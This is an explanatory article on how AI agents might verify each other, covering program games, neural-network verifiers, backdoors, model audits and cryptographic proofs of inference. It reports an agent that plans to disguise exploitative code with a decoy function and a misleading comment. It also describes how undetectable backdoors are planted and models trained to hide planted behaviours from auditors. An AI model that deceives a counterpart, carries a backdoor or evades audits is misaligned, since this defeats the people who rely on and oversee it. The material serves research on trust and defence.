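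3. The new program runs in a sandbox, an isolated test environment. If it crashes or fails a test, the model gets the error message.
4. The two programs play several games, and the model gets a record of every state, action and reward.
5. An optimiser uses this feedback to revise the model's instructions, and the model writes a better reply. Steps 2 to 5 repeat a set number of times.
6. The agents swap roles. After a set number of swaps, the algorithm keeps whichever pair of programs had the highest combined payoff.

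Lin and colleagues tried this on three small games in which both players always receive the same payoff. In the Climbing Game, each player gets 11 if both choose the first action and 7 if both choose the second, but loses 30 if they choose differently between these two. The first action is therefore risky for a player who doesn't know what the other will do. Knowing the other's code removes that risk, and the agents reached the best combined payoff of 22 immediately. They also reached the best outcome in the other two games, in one case after a single update.

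Results were worse on a harder task, in which two agents had to collect food on a 5 × 5 grid and pick up each item together. Some games came close to the best possible score, but the average score fluctuated and fell in the later updates. Some programs crashed. The algorithm returned the pair of programs from the sixteenth update.

None of these tasks is a social dilemma. The agents share payoffs, so neither can gain by exploiting the other, and neither has a reason to lie about its code. Lin and colleagues justify the open exchange of code by citing fully cooperative settings and training in which one system plays against itself. Keeping the pair with the highest combined payoff also makes sense only for a designer who controls both agents. The experiments again included no comparison without code, and o4-mini might have chosen the 11 from the payoffs alone.

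The finished programs don't read each other's code. In the Climbing Game, both play the first action every time. The model took the other program into account when writing its own, but the program it wrote would not protect its owner if the other program later changed.

*Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026) describes a similar method, in which a model receives its opponents' source code and writes the best program against them. When there are too many opponents, the model can instead get a summary of their behaviour, which a language model can write from a separate prompt. The new program then depends on the summary's accuracy.

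### Experiments with 2026 models

*RevengeBench* (Rahmani, Dziadzio and colleagues, 2026) makes the comparison that the 2025 experiments lack. Five language models wrote programs to beat 20 fixed opponents in four competitive games, improving them over five rounds. In some attempts the models had only the rules of the game, while in others they had the opponent's true source code or a reconstruction of it based on watching the opponent play. The researchers ran 540 tournaments, with about 81,000 simulated games.

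Every model won most often with the true code, less often with the reconstruction, and least often with no code. Weaker models gained the most, because stronger ones found good strategies through play alone. This is good evidence that language models can use an opponent's code to beat it, and the opponents were not trivial, since the longest programs in the wider benchmark run to more than 400 lines. The experiment does not show that reading code helps two agents cooperate, and it suggests that a program others can read needs to be hard to exploit.

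Glass tested cooperation directly in August 2026, using strategies written in ordinary English. One player, the dictator, has 60 units of money and either splits them equally with the other player or keeps them all. Claude Opus 4.6 reads both players' strategies and decides what the dictator's strategy requires. Each pair plays twice, swapping roles, and each extra unit is worth less to a player than the one before. Over both games, a player's payoff is 6.87 if both share and 4.11 if neither does. If only one shares, that player gets 3.43 and the other gets 7.55, so the payoffs form a Prisoner's Dilemma.

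Nine strategies played each other and themselves. The winner, with 59.06 points, shares with anyone who would share with it. Always sharing scored 48.08 and always taking scored 40.43. All seven strategies that considered the other player's text beat both. When Glass had two other models repeat the 81 decisions, GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with Opus on 79 and Claude Fable 5 agreed on 78.

Current models therefore interpret short, plain statements of strategy consistently. They also handle the circular case in which two copies of the winning strategy meet and each will share only if the other would. DupocBot resolves this circularity using Löb's theorem, but here the model simply chose sharing. Glass attributes that choice to the model judging the game, not to the strategies, so a different judge could choose differently.

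The tournament leaves out deception, because the judge carries out whatever a player's strategy document says. Glass argues that descriptions are realistic to study because what people know about an organisation or an AI system usually comes from an investigation. That is true, but outside the game somebody has to verify that the description is accurate.

### How reading goes wrong

The simplest failure is an honest misreading. In Glass's tournament, the three models disagreed on five of the 81 decisions, all of them borderline, such as whether a strategy counts as reciprocal. A dictator who shares with the wrong player loses 0.68, but a player whom others wrongly judge uncooperative loses 3.43 each time. Players therefore benefit from being easy to understand as well as cooperative. A model may also refuse to read a strategy. Claude Fable 5's cybersecurity filters blocked eight decisions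 involving one harmless strategy, so an older model made them instead.

Comments are another weak point, because they have no effect on what a program does. In Lin and colleagues' Climbing Game, one program contains the comment "I am matching your cooperation. Please keep playing 0." and the other contains a comment asking its partner to match it. Both comments are accurate, but a defecting program could contain the same words. SPARC shows that models can manage without comments, but not whether they would believe false ones, because Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner only deleted comments and didn't falsify any.

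The clearest case of code written to mislead its reader comes from one of the Coin Game runs. An agent told to deceive where useful noticed that its opponent followed a predictable rule, and planned to simulate the opponent's next move and exploit it. To hide this, it planned to reuse the opponent's own functions so that its program would look "harmless and familiar", include a decoy function with an innocent name, and add a comment describing the program as a slightly improved simple rule.

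The program that the model then wrote contains neither the decoy nor the comment, and anyone who follows the code can see the simulation. The model therefore mostly failed to carry out the disguise it had planned. A better disguise would have made little difference because, according to the deceptive agent's analysis, the opponent's program checked the other side's code only for a feature unrelated to the strategy.

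### The model that wrote the program

Duclaux and colleagues point out that in the theory a "program" may be source code, model weights or even a company's bylaws. In these experiments it is always a short text that a person or a model wrote for the game, and no player reads the model itself.

This does no harm within a single game, because the submitted program alone chooses the moves, but it matters once the agents meet again. The Coin Game agent set out its plan to deceive in a description of its strategy that the opponent never saw. An opponent that understood every line of the agent's code would have known how it played at that stage, but not the model's plan for its next program.

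An agent could leave some real decisions, such as whether to match a competitor's price, to a short program. Negotiating a supply contract requires the model's judgement at every step, so a short program can't replace the model there. The agent's behaviour then depends on the model's weights, the prompt and the memory, and any readable program it offers only describes how it will behave. A counterpart would have to inspect the model itself to rely on that description.

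## Can an agent tell what a neural network will do by inspecting it?

Suppose an agent's owner discloses its model's weights and separately proves that they are genuine, complete and the ones actually running. The other agent can then read the whole model, as players in a program game can read each other's programs. But the weights are billions of numbers, and nobody can tell what the model will do by reading them.

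An agent can try to prove that a network has a certain property, or it can audit the network by testing it and examining its internal activity. Proofs can cover every input in a given range, but so far they work only for simple properties, mostly of small networks. Audits work on large language models, but auditors often miss what they are looking for.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951, concerns properties that depend only on what a program outputs for each input. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly determine for every program whether it has the property.

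For example, suppose a checker could always tell whether a program will output "cooperate". For any program P, we can write a new program that runs P, ignores its result and then outputs "cooperate". The new program outputs "cooperate" exactly when P finishes, so the checker could tell whether any program ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for all programs, so no such checker can exist.

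The theorem applies only to methods that must give the right answer for every program. An agent that checks a counterpart can settle for less:

- It can prove facts about one particular program. The proof that two copy-matchers cooperate takes a few lines.
- It can ask a bounded question, such as whether a program cooperates on a certain input within a million steps, and find out by running it.
- It can approve a program only when it finds a proof, and otherwise treat the program as unsafe. DupocBot does this.
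- It can insist on programs that are easy to check, such as ones in which every loop has a maximum length.

A single pass through a neural network takes a fixed number of steps on inputs of limited precision, so in principle an inspector could check any property by trying every input. In practice there are far too many inputs. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, each from 0 to 255, which allows about 10⁷³⁹⁸ different images. The obstacle to checking a single network is therefore the amount of computation required, not Rice's theorem. The theorem becomes relevant again for a complete agent, which can run its model repeatedly, write to a memory and call other programs with no fixed limit.

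### Proving bounds on a network

Neural network verifiers analyze whole ranges of inputs at once instead of trying each input. In bound propagation, the verifier starts with a range for each input variable and works through the network layer by layer, calculating a range for each intermediate value that is certain to contain it.

Many networks use a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into 0. Consider a tiny network that computes y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5) for x between 0 and 1. The simplest form of bound propagation tracks only the lowest and highest possible values:

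1. ReLU(x) is between 0 and 1.
2. x − 0.5 is between −0.5 and 0.5, so ReLU(x − 0.5) is between 0 and 0.5.
3. y is therefore at least 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 and at most 1 − 0 = 1.

The true range is much narrower, from 0 to 0.5. If x is at most 0.5, the second term is 0 and y equals x. If x is larger, y is x − (x − 0.5), which is 0.5. The calculated range is too wide because step 3 treats the two terms as if they varied independently. Its lower bound, for example, would require x to be 0 in the first term and 1 in the second. If the network's owner claimed that y never exceeds 0.6, the claim would be true, but this method could not confirm it.

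Better verifiers track how each value depends on the input. For x between 0 and 1, ReLU(x) is x, and ReLU(x − 0.5) lies between the lines x − 0.5 and 0.5x. So y is at most x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5 and at least x − 0.5x = 0.5x, which is never negative. These bounds give the exact range of y, which is 0 to 0.5.

In a larger network, the verifier searches for the lines that give the tightest bounds. If the bounds are still too loose, it splits the problem into cases and bounds each one separately. For example, the input to a certain ReLU might be positive in one case and negative in the other. This method, called branch and bound, can in principle settle any such question about a ReLU network, but each split can double the number of cases.

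### What verifiers can handle now

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report on an annual contest between verifiers. The winner, α,β-CROWN, uses linear bounds with branch and bound. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in the main track, proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182. That is 94 per cent, but the participants voted on which benchmarks to include, so it is not a success rate for arbitrary questions. The networks vary widely in size:

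| Network | Parameters | What a verifier tries to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifier | 4,000 | Every point in a box around a sentence's paraphrases gets the same label |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | The turning advice is acceptable over a range of flight conditions |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | The label stays the same if every colour value shifts by up to 1/255 |
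| Database and video-streaming networks | 33,000–37 million | Errors stay within bounds, or a larger input gives a larger output |
| VGGNet-16 image classifier | 138 million | The label stays the same if certain pixels change |

A network's size only partly determines how hard it is to verify. Some image-generating networks in the contest have up to 68 million parameters but only five inputs, so the verifier has a small space of inputs to cover. Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, are especially hard to verify. The vision transformers in the table have only two or three layers for this reason, and they classify only about 60 per cent of ordinary images correctly.

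Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this can make them less accurate. The contest included image classifiers trained so that a verifier could prove that small changes to an image would not change its label. One network, trained to withstand changes of up to 2/255, labelled 83.5 per cent of test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could certify 66.0 per cent. A network of the same design, trained to withstand changes of up to 8/255, labelled 57.2 per cent correctly, and 35.5 per cent were certified. Across six such networks, 5 per cent of 60,000 checks were still unfinished after 1,000 seconds each.

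Verifiers can also be wrong. The winner gave one answer that was incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample, and the fourth-placed tool gave 94 such answers. A distrustful counterpart would therefore want to choose the verifier or check its work. The organisers hope eventually to require each tool to produce a checkable proof whenever it reports that a property holds. An agent's owner could then run the computationally demanding search and give the counterpart only the finished proof to check.

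### Why "cooperates in negotiation" is not yet such a property

Each property in the contest specifies a range of numerical inputs and a condition on the numerical outputs. "This agent cooperates in negotiation" has neither. Its inputs are all possible conversations, including messages designed to trick the agent, and nobody knows how to describe that set with numerical limits. Its output is a long series of words and actions, and whether they amount to cooperation depends on what they mean. A language model also produces its answer one piece at a time, feeding each piece back in as input, so a verifier would have to follow thousands of passes through the network.

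The sentence classifier shows how far verification is from handling language. It is part of a benchmark that includes questions about whether a chatbot is human. A separate language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers. The researchers generate paraphrases, draw the smallest box that contains all the paraphrases' numbers, and use a verifier to try to prove that a small network gives every point in the box the right label. The proof covers the small network but not the language model that produced the numbers, and a paraphrase the researchers didn't generate could fall outside the box.

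Scale is a further problem. A language model with 70 billion parameters is about 500 times the size of VGGNet-16 and nearly a million times the size of the vision transformers.

Agents could still use verification for narrow decisions. Suppose a procurement agent lets a small network with a few numerical inputs make the final decision on a price. Verifiers can already check properties such as "a better offer never makes acceptance less likely". This is similar to the rule that a larger input to the database networks must give a larger output. The counterpart would then have a guarantee about the small network, but not about the language model that chooses its inputs.

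### Backdoors that no efficient inspector can find

A backdoor is a hidden mechanism that lets anyone with a secret key change a network's output by slightly altering its input. It is more dangerous than a failed verification because the network can appear normal under inspection. When verification fails, the inspecting agent at least knows that it has no proof.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that hires a company to train a network for approving loans. The company could keep the key to a backdoor in the network and sell applicants advice on which small details to change to get approved. Similarly, an agent's owner could use a backdoor to make the agent defect at a chosen moment, as long as the owner could get a suitably altered input to it.

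Goldwasser and colleagues call a backdoor undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the backdoored network from an honestly trained one noticeably better than guessing. An algorithm is efficient here if its running time grows at most polynomially with the size of the network. Their results depend on whether the inspector sees the weights.

If an inspector has only black-box access, meaning it can see a model's inputs and outputs but not its workings, a dishonest trainer can plant an undetectable backdoor in any model. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. The trainer adds a routine that treats part of each input as a message and part as a digital signature, and overrides the network's output if the signature is valid. Only someone with the key can produce a valid signature, so nobody else can efficiently find an input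 on which the altered model behaves differently, even by reading the code. However, someone who reads the code might notice the signature checker and realize that the model has been tampered with.

The white-box result, for an inspector who sees all the weights and the training data, is much narrower. It covers certain networks with one hidden layer, whose first-layer weights are random numbers that training leaves unchanged. The dishonest trainer follows the agreed procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with those random numbers. They still look random but contain a secret pattern, and adding that pattern to an input changes the network's answer. The proof depends on the type of network:

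- For networks that use cosine functions, detecting the pattern would be as hard as solving lattice problems, which many cryptographers believe no efficient algorithm can solve.
- For ReLU networks, the proof assumes that it is hard to find a sparse pattern hidden in random data, a problem known as sparse PCA.

This white-box backdoor has weaknesses. Anyone who sees an input before and after the alteration can subtract one from the other to learn the secret pattern. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) add in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that, in the cosine version, someone without the key can efficiently find alterations that work better than the backdoor's own.

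Bogdanov and colleagues extend white-box undetectability to deep networks, again with a random and unchanging first layer. Their backdoor makes very different inputs produce nearly the same output, so it doesn't let the key holder choose the output freely. They also describe a 2024 construction that covers some language models, but it relies on a form of code scrambling that is far too inefficient for practical use. These results mean that no efficient inspection method can work for every network, but they don't show that someone could hide a backdoor in the weights of an ordinarily trained language model from every efficient inspector.

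### Removing a backdoor without finding it

An inspector may be able to disable a backdoor without finding it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none.

The simplest example is a program that adds whole numbers, with results that wrap around at some limit n, and is wrong on 15 per cent of inputs. To add x and y safely, an agent can choose a random number u, use the program to compute x + u and y − u, and then use it again to add the two results. This gives x + y because u cancels out. Each of the three calls has a random input, so a trap set for x and y is unlikely to affect the answer. All three calls are correct about 61 per cent of the time, so repeating the procedure with new random numbers and taking the majority answer makes an error very unlikely.

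The method works because addition has a structure that lets the user replace a suspicious question with random ones. Goldwasser and colleagues prove similar results for networks when the correct answers are close to a linear or polynomial function, or to a function from a class that includes small decision trees. Any assumptions they make about the network are easy to check, and they need only black-box access. But nobody has shown that good negotiating decisions have such a structure. The method also produces a cleaned-up version of the network's decisions, so it would protect the counterpart only if the agent's owner agreed to use that version.

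Other ways to neutralise a backdoor are less reliable. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues considered adding random noise to the inputs, but this works only if the defender knows roughly how large the trainer's alterations are. Further training may also fail, because the same researchers show how to rebuild any network so that it computes the same outputs but ordinary training no longer changes it.

Defenders have better prospects against backdoors that come from corrupted training data. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) studies attackers who can influence a model only through the labels on its training examples. If the model can learn from those labels the secret rule for which inputs should trigger the backdoor, a defender with as many labelled examples can learn it too by repeating the training. Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters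 fit this prediction. The attack and the defender's reconstruction both succeeded when the rule was easy to learn, and both stayed at chance when it was cryptographically hard.

This gives little protection against a dishonest owner. The defender needs examples of inputs that trigger the backdoor, which a counterpart would not normally have. Kaneko also notes that reconstructing a backdoor is a different problem from detecting one. The owner controls the whole training process and can write to the weights directly, and the result doesn't cover backdoors planted that way.

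### Auditing models with planted behaviours

For large language models, the practical alternative to proof is an audit, in which people or AI agents look for hidden behaviour using whatever tools they have. Researchers measure how well audits work by training a model to have a hidden behaviour and asking an auditor to find it. In a 2025 exercise by Marks and colleagues, three of four human teams found the model's hidden objective. Such exercises are hard to repeat because people who know the answer cannot take part again.

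*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) uses an AI agent as the auditor instead. The researchers trained 56 versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests or telling users they are right when they are wrong. They made four versions for each behaviour by combining two ways of planting it with two ways of training the model not to confess. They planted the behaviour using either example conversations or invented documents that describe the model as behaving that way. They then trained the model to conceal it, either by having it imitate answers that revealed nothing or by a method that also penalised confessions.

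The auditor is Claude Haiku 4.5. It can chat with the model, and in most tests it has one other tool. After writing 25,000 tokens (words or parts of words), it makes ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. The audit succeeds if another language model judges that at least one guess is right. Each model went through 16 audits with each set of tools.

The most useful tools make the model produce text outside its usual role. In text completion, the model continues raw text instead of answering as an assistant. In user sampling, it writes the user's next message. In prefilling, the auditor writes the beginning of the model's answer. In the "assisted" versions, another model generates many different prompts for the auditor.

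| Tool added to ordinary chat | Access needed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Black-box | 35.5% |
| Assisted text completion | Black-box | 58.0% |
| Assisted user sampling | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Assisted prefilling | Black-box | 51.6% |
| Summaries of automated test conversations | Black-box | 30.9% |
| Adjusting activations to encourage honesty | White-box | 22.3% |

Without assistance, the auditor did no better with text completion, user sampling and prefilling than with ordinary chat. It often failed to use these techniques or used them badly.

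### Does seeing the weights help?

White-box tools, which use a model's internals, helped with some models and hurt with others. They included sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations down into features that people can interpret, and activation oracles, which are models that describe activations in words. On the easiest models to audit, which learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker concealment training, the tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. On models with the stronger concealment training, they lowered it by 3 to 4 percentage points.

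These averages include some large gains. One easy model criticised proposed AI regulations whenever a user discussed specific legislation. The auditor identified this behaviour in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone, 8 with sparse autoencoders and 14 with activation oracles. But it succeeded 15 times with assisted prefilling and 15 times with assisted text completion, neither of which needs access to activations.

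Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could produce good evidence without helping the auditor. Sparse autoencoders picked out features related to competitive programming in a model that cheated on programming tests, but the auditor kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, is far from the strongest model now available, and a more capable one might make better use of the same evidence.

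Disclosing the weights may still be useful. Text completion and user sampling require changing the format of the model's input, which a company that offers only a chat service may not allow. A counterpart with the weights can run these tests on its own machines, as often as it likes, without the owner seeing them. On this evidence, being able to test the model freely may be more useful than being able to examine its activations.

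### False alarms and unrealistic targets

The success rates in AuditBench don't measure false alarms, since every model has a planted behaviour to find. The auditor also makes ten guesses, and an audit counts as a success even if nine are wrong. An agent that refused to deal with any model its auditor suspected would refuse almost every model. Some tools also created false leads. For example, models often reported faults they didn't have when the researchers adjusted their activations to encourage honesty.

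Planted behaviours may also be easier to find than ones that arise naturally in training. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that their models received narrow extra training, which tends to change a small, recognisable part of a model's activity. A tendency that developed gradually throughout training could be more spread out.

When two agents have different owners, however, a planted behaviour is a realistic threat, because an owner who wants to cheat may train the model to do so. AuditBench may still be too easy a test of this threat. Its models learned to resist direct attempts to make them confess, but not to evade the auditor's particular tools. An owner who knew which tools the counterpart would use could train the model to evade them. The owner could also limit the bad behaviour to a rare situation that an auditor is unlikely to test.

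### What an audit can certify to a distrustful counterpart

A verifier can certify that a small network satisfies a precise numerical property for every input in a stated range. The counterpart must still trust the verifier or check its proof, and must allow for rounding errors in the computer that runs the network.

An audit of a language model can certify only that a particular auditor, with particular tools and a particular amount of effort, found nothing wrong. That finding applies only to the combination of weights, prompt and other parts that the auditor tested.

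How much a clean audit should raise an agent's confidence in its counterpart depends on the audit's detection and false-alarm rates. In the disk-space game with a loss of 10, the threshold for cooperating was five sixths (about 83 per cent). The table shows how sure an agent should be that its counterpart is honest after an audit finds nothing, if it was 70 per cent sure beforehand and has no other doubts.

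| Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Probability that the counterpart is honest |
|---|---|---|
| 58% | 0% | 85% |
| 58% | 20% | 82% |
| 22% | 0% | 75% |

The 58 per cent detection rate is the overall success rate of AuditBench's best tool, and the 22 per cent rate is the average across tools on its hardest group of models. The false-alarm rates are invented. With a 58 per cent detection rate and no false alarms, a clean audit is just enough to justify cooperation. False alarms make a pass weaker evidence of honesty, because honest counterparts then pass less often.

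The lower detection rate is more realistic for a counterpart that intends to cheat, because its owner can choose training that makes the model hard to audit. The hardest models to audit in AuditBench learned from example conversations and had the stronger concealment training. On those models, no tool raised the auditor's success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points over ordinary chat.

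## Can an agent prove which model it is running?

An audit covers only the system that the auditor tested. If an owner submits one model for audit and negotiates with another, the audit doesn't apply to the second model, however thorough it was. The agent therefore has to show the other side, called the checker here, that the audited system produced the message the agent just sent.

The owner first publishes a commitment, a short string that fixes which system is meant. There are then three main ways to link an output to that system: the owner can supply a mathematical proof, a processor can sign a statement about what it is running, or someone can rerun the computation.

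### Committing to a whole agent

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short string. SHA-256, a common one, produces 256 bits. Changing one weight in a model gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows how to find two files with the same hash. An owner who has published a model's hash therefore can't later claim it was the hash of a different file.

The hash of a large set of weights reveals almost nothing about them, but a checker may be able to work out a short prompt from its hash. If the prompt contains "never pay more than 500 dollars", the checker could hash the same sentence with every plausible price until one hash matches. Owners prevent this by adding a long random number to the prompt file before they hash it.

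Because the same weights can serve opposite purposes, the commitment has to cover more than the model:

- the weights in their exact numerical format, and the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens
- the prompt
- the decoding settings, which control how the model picks each word, including any random seed
- the tools, with their code and permissions
- the software that runs the model and connects it to the tools

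Zhou (2026), in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, shows why the tools matter. An agent certified to write and test code adds a web browser from a plugin marketplace. Its program hasn't changed, so a hash of the program alone still matches. Zhou's certificates therefore contain a hash of every tool's name, version, code and permissions, and the agent loses access to protected resources as soon as the current hash differs from the certified one. This works less well for closed-source tools, because Zhou can hash only their public description. A provider could change what a tool does without changing the hash.

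Memory and conversation history change too often to go into a long-lived commitment, so the owner can treat them as part of the input and commit to them at the start of each session.

A commitment also doesn't show where a model came from. Lim and Yong (2026) point out in *Seal, Then Sample* that it binds particular weights, not a marketing name. If an owner registers a cheap model under an expensive model's name, every later proof will succeed. The checker should therefore get the hash from the auditor who tested the system, not from the owner.

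### Turning a network into equations

A zero-knowledge proof of inference shows that a committed model produces a certain output from a certain input, without revealing the weights. The owner first has to express the network as an arithmetic circuit, a long list of additions and multiplications of whole numbers. The process runs roughly as follows:

1. The owner converts the model to whole numbers, with a fixed rule for every rounding, and commits to the weights.
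2. The owner runs the model and commits to all the intermediate values.
3. The owner proves that these values satisfy the equations for every matrix multiplication.
4. Some functions are not sums or products, such as the one that turns scores into probabilities. For these, the owner proves that each pair of input and output appears in a fixed table.
5. The checker verifies the proof using only the commitment, the input and the output.

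There are too many steps for the checker to go through one by one. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a system whose proof for 4,096 tokens of text involves about 108 billion table lookups. Proofs have to compress all this work, and they often use the sumcheck protocol, which proves that a very long sum has a certain total.

Take the formula g(x, y) = 1 + 2x + 3xy. The owner claims that its four values, with x and y each 0 or 1, add up to 11.

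1. The owner adds up the terms over y only and sends the result, 2 + 7x. The checker confirms that its values at x = 0 and x = 1, which are 2 and 9, add up to 11.
2. The checker picks a random number for x, say 5. The formula 2 + 7x then gives 37, so the owner must show that g(5, 0) + g(5, 1) = 37.
3. The owner sends g(5, y) = 11 + 15y. The checker confirms that 11 + 26 = 37 and picks a random y, say 4.
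4. The checker verifies one value, g(5, 4) = 71, against the commitment.

If the true total is 11 but the owner claims 12, the owner has to send a false formula in step 1. The false formula and the true one are different straight lines, which cross at most once, so a random x almost always leaves the owner with another false claim. The last false claim contradicts the commitment. Each round halves the number of terms, so a sum of a billion terms takes about 30 rounds.

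In practice the owner can send the whole proof at once, without exchanging messages with the other side, by deriving the "random" numbers from a hash of everything committed so far. To make the proof zero-knowledge, the owner also masks its messages with random values so that they reveal nothing about the weights.

### What proofs cost now

In 2024 the leading system, zkLLM, needed 803 seconds to prove a 13-billion-parameter model's computation on 2,048 tokens. Solberg's Sable proves the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-32B's computation on 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor (GPU). Per parameter and token, Sable is 40 to 64 times faster, depending on the workload, though part of the gain comes from a newer chip.

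The largest model proved so far is Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion of them active for each token. The AI company Anthropic released FlashProve, the system that proved it, in November 2026. FlashProve handles about 110 tokens per second on one H100, a data-centre GPU made by Nvidia, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic, an earlier system took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model.

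| System | Model | What the proof covers | Proving time | Proof size | Checking time | Hides weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama 2, 7 billion | One full inference | 388 s | 183 kB | 2.4 s | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 s | 135 MiB | 19 s | No |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 16,384 tokens | 398 s | 346 MiB | 40 s | No |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion | 24 requests of 1,024 tokens | 223 s | 19 MB per request | 17 s per request | Yes |

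The zkLLM row comes from tests in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026). The systems ran on different hardware, so their times aren't directly comparable. FlashProve's speed also depends on handling many requests together. For a single request with a 1,024-token prompt, FlashProve takes 58.8 seconds to prove one further token, according to *Maverick* (2026), a paper on a different method that also tested Llama 4.

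Proving still takes far more computing time than running the model. FlashProve uses 70 to 95 times as much GPU time as ordinary software processing the same text. Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as its own engine takes to run the model, and about 90 times as long as a faster commercial-style setup. The cost in money is high for a chat but very low for a supply contract. Solberg puts a 4,096-token proof at 6.4 cents, so 20 such proofs, one for each message in a negotiation, would cost about $1.28 and take half an hour on one GPU.

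### What the proofs leave out

Models normally use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds after every step, so the result depends on the order of the steps. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101. GPUs change the order of additions depending on how many requests they are handling, so the same prompt can give different results.

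Proof systems avoid this by proving a whole-number version of the model, which the owner must then use for the negotiation. This version isn't quite the same model as the original. On a standard text, Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B picks the same most likely next token as the original at 86.3 per cent of positions. The two are closer on whole tasks, with Sable's version scoring 81.8 per cent on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, against 83.2 for the original. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 replies written by ordinary floating-point software matched the top choice of FlashProve's whole-number model at every position. An auditor should therefore test the whole-number version, since that is the one the proof identifies.

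The two systems also differ in what they prove about a reply. By default, a FlashProve proof covers one token, and it doesn't cover random sampling. Solberg notes that if the owner cuts a reply short, FlashProve accepts it as a shorter reply. In a negotiation, "we accept, provided that you deliver by May" could become "we accept". Sable proves every token of the reply and the rule for when it ends. It also fixes the random seed using a number supplied by the checker, so the owner can't keep regenerating the reply until a favourable one appears.

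Sable isn't zero-knowledge, however. About 19,000 proofs would reveal the weights, so it suits open models and trusted auditors. FlashProve hides the weights but not the model's architecture, and its checker needs the prompt as well as the reply. That is a serious drawback for a negotiating agent, whose prompt may contain the highest price it is allowed to pay.

### Proving only part of the computation

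An owner can reduce the work by proving only some parts of the computation. Lim and Yong split Llama 2 70B into 163 parts. The owner commits to the values passed between the parts, then proves the first, the last and three others chosen at random. This took 1,259 seconds on a large computer without GPUs, and the proof was only 4.3 MiB.

The guarantee is therefore weak. If one of the 161 middle parts is false, a single check has a 3/161 (1.9 per cent) chance of catching it. It takes 37 independent checks to have a 50 per cent chance of catching the fault, and 160 to have a 95 per cent chance.

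The random choice of which parts to prove must also come from outside the owner's control. If the owner's commitment determines the choice, the owner can alter the commitment slightly and try again until the choice misses the false part. Lim and Yong measured 12.5 milliseconds per attempt on the small model GPT-2. At that speed, the owner could expect to get past a check with a 99 per cent chance of catching the fault in only about a second. They therefore require the owner to register one commitment before the checker reveals a random number.

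*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* takes sampling further by opening only the values along a path through the network. On Llama 2 7B, committing to the whole computation takes 5.8 milliseconds and checking takes 12.4. *Maverick* has the checker take part while the model runs. For Llama 4, the checker stores 3.3 GB of data instead of about 400 GB of weights, and the server does no work beyond running the model. Both methods take far less computation than a full proof, but the first leaves most of the model's computation unchecked, and the second requires the checker to do some work for every token.

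### A signed statement from the processor

A trusted execution environment isolates a program from everyone else who uses the machine, including its owner. The processor contains a secret key from its manufacturer and uses it to sign reports about what it is running. The exchange works like this:

1. The processor loads the agent's software into protected memory and hashes it. This hash is called the measurement. The software in turn hashes the weights as it loads them and refuses to run if they don't match the commitment.
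2. The checker sends a fresh random number.
3. The processor signs a report containing the measurement, the random number and a public key that the protected program has just created.
4. The checker verifies the signature against the manufacturer's certificate, compares the measurement with the one the auditor published, and confirms that the random number is its own.
5. The checker encrypts its messages with the public key, so that only the protected program can read them.

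The random number stops the owner from reusing an old report. Without the public key, the owner could obtain a genuine report from one machine and answer the messages from another.

The measurement is useful only if the checker knows which software it identifies. Someone the checker trusts has to examine the code and confirm that it produces this hash. The code must also load everything that affects the agent's behaviour. Zhou notes that an agent with a valid report is still a threat if it can acquire new tools without changing the measurement.

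The main advantage of confidential computing is speed. Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs*, found that the H100's protected mode slowed most language-model queries by less than 7 per cent, and large models hardly at all, because most of the delay comes from moving data between processor and GPU. The model does not have to be converted to whole numbers, and both weights and prompts can stay secret. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, describes a demonstration in which Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the nonprofit OpenMined inspected each other's code and then ran it on private data from several organisations. Harack thinks this approach could be used at scale today.

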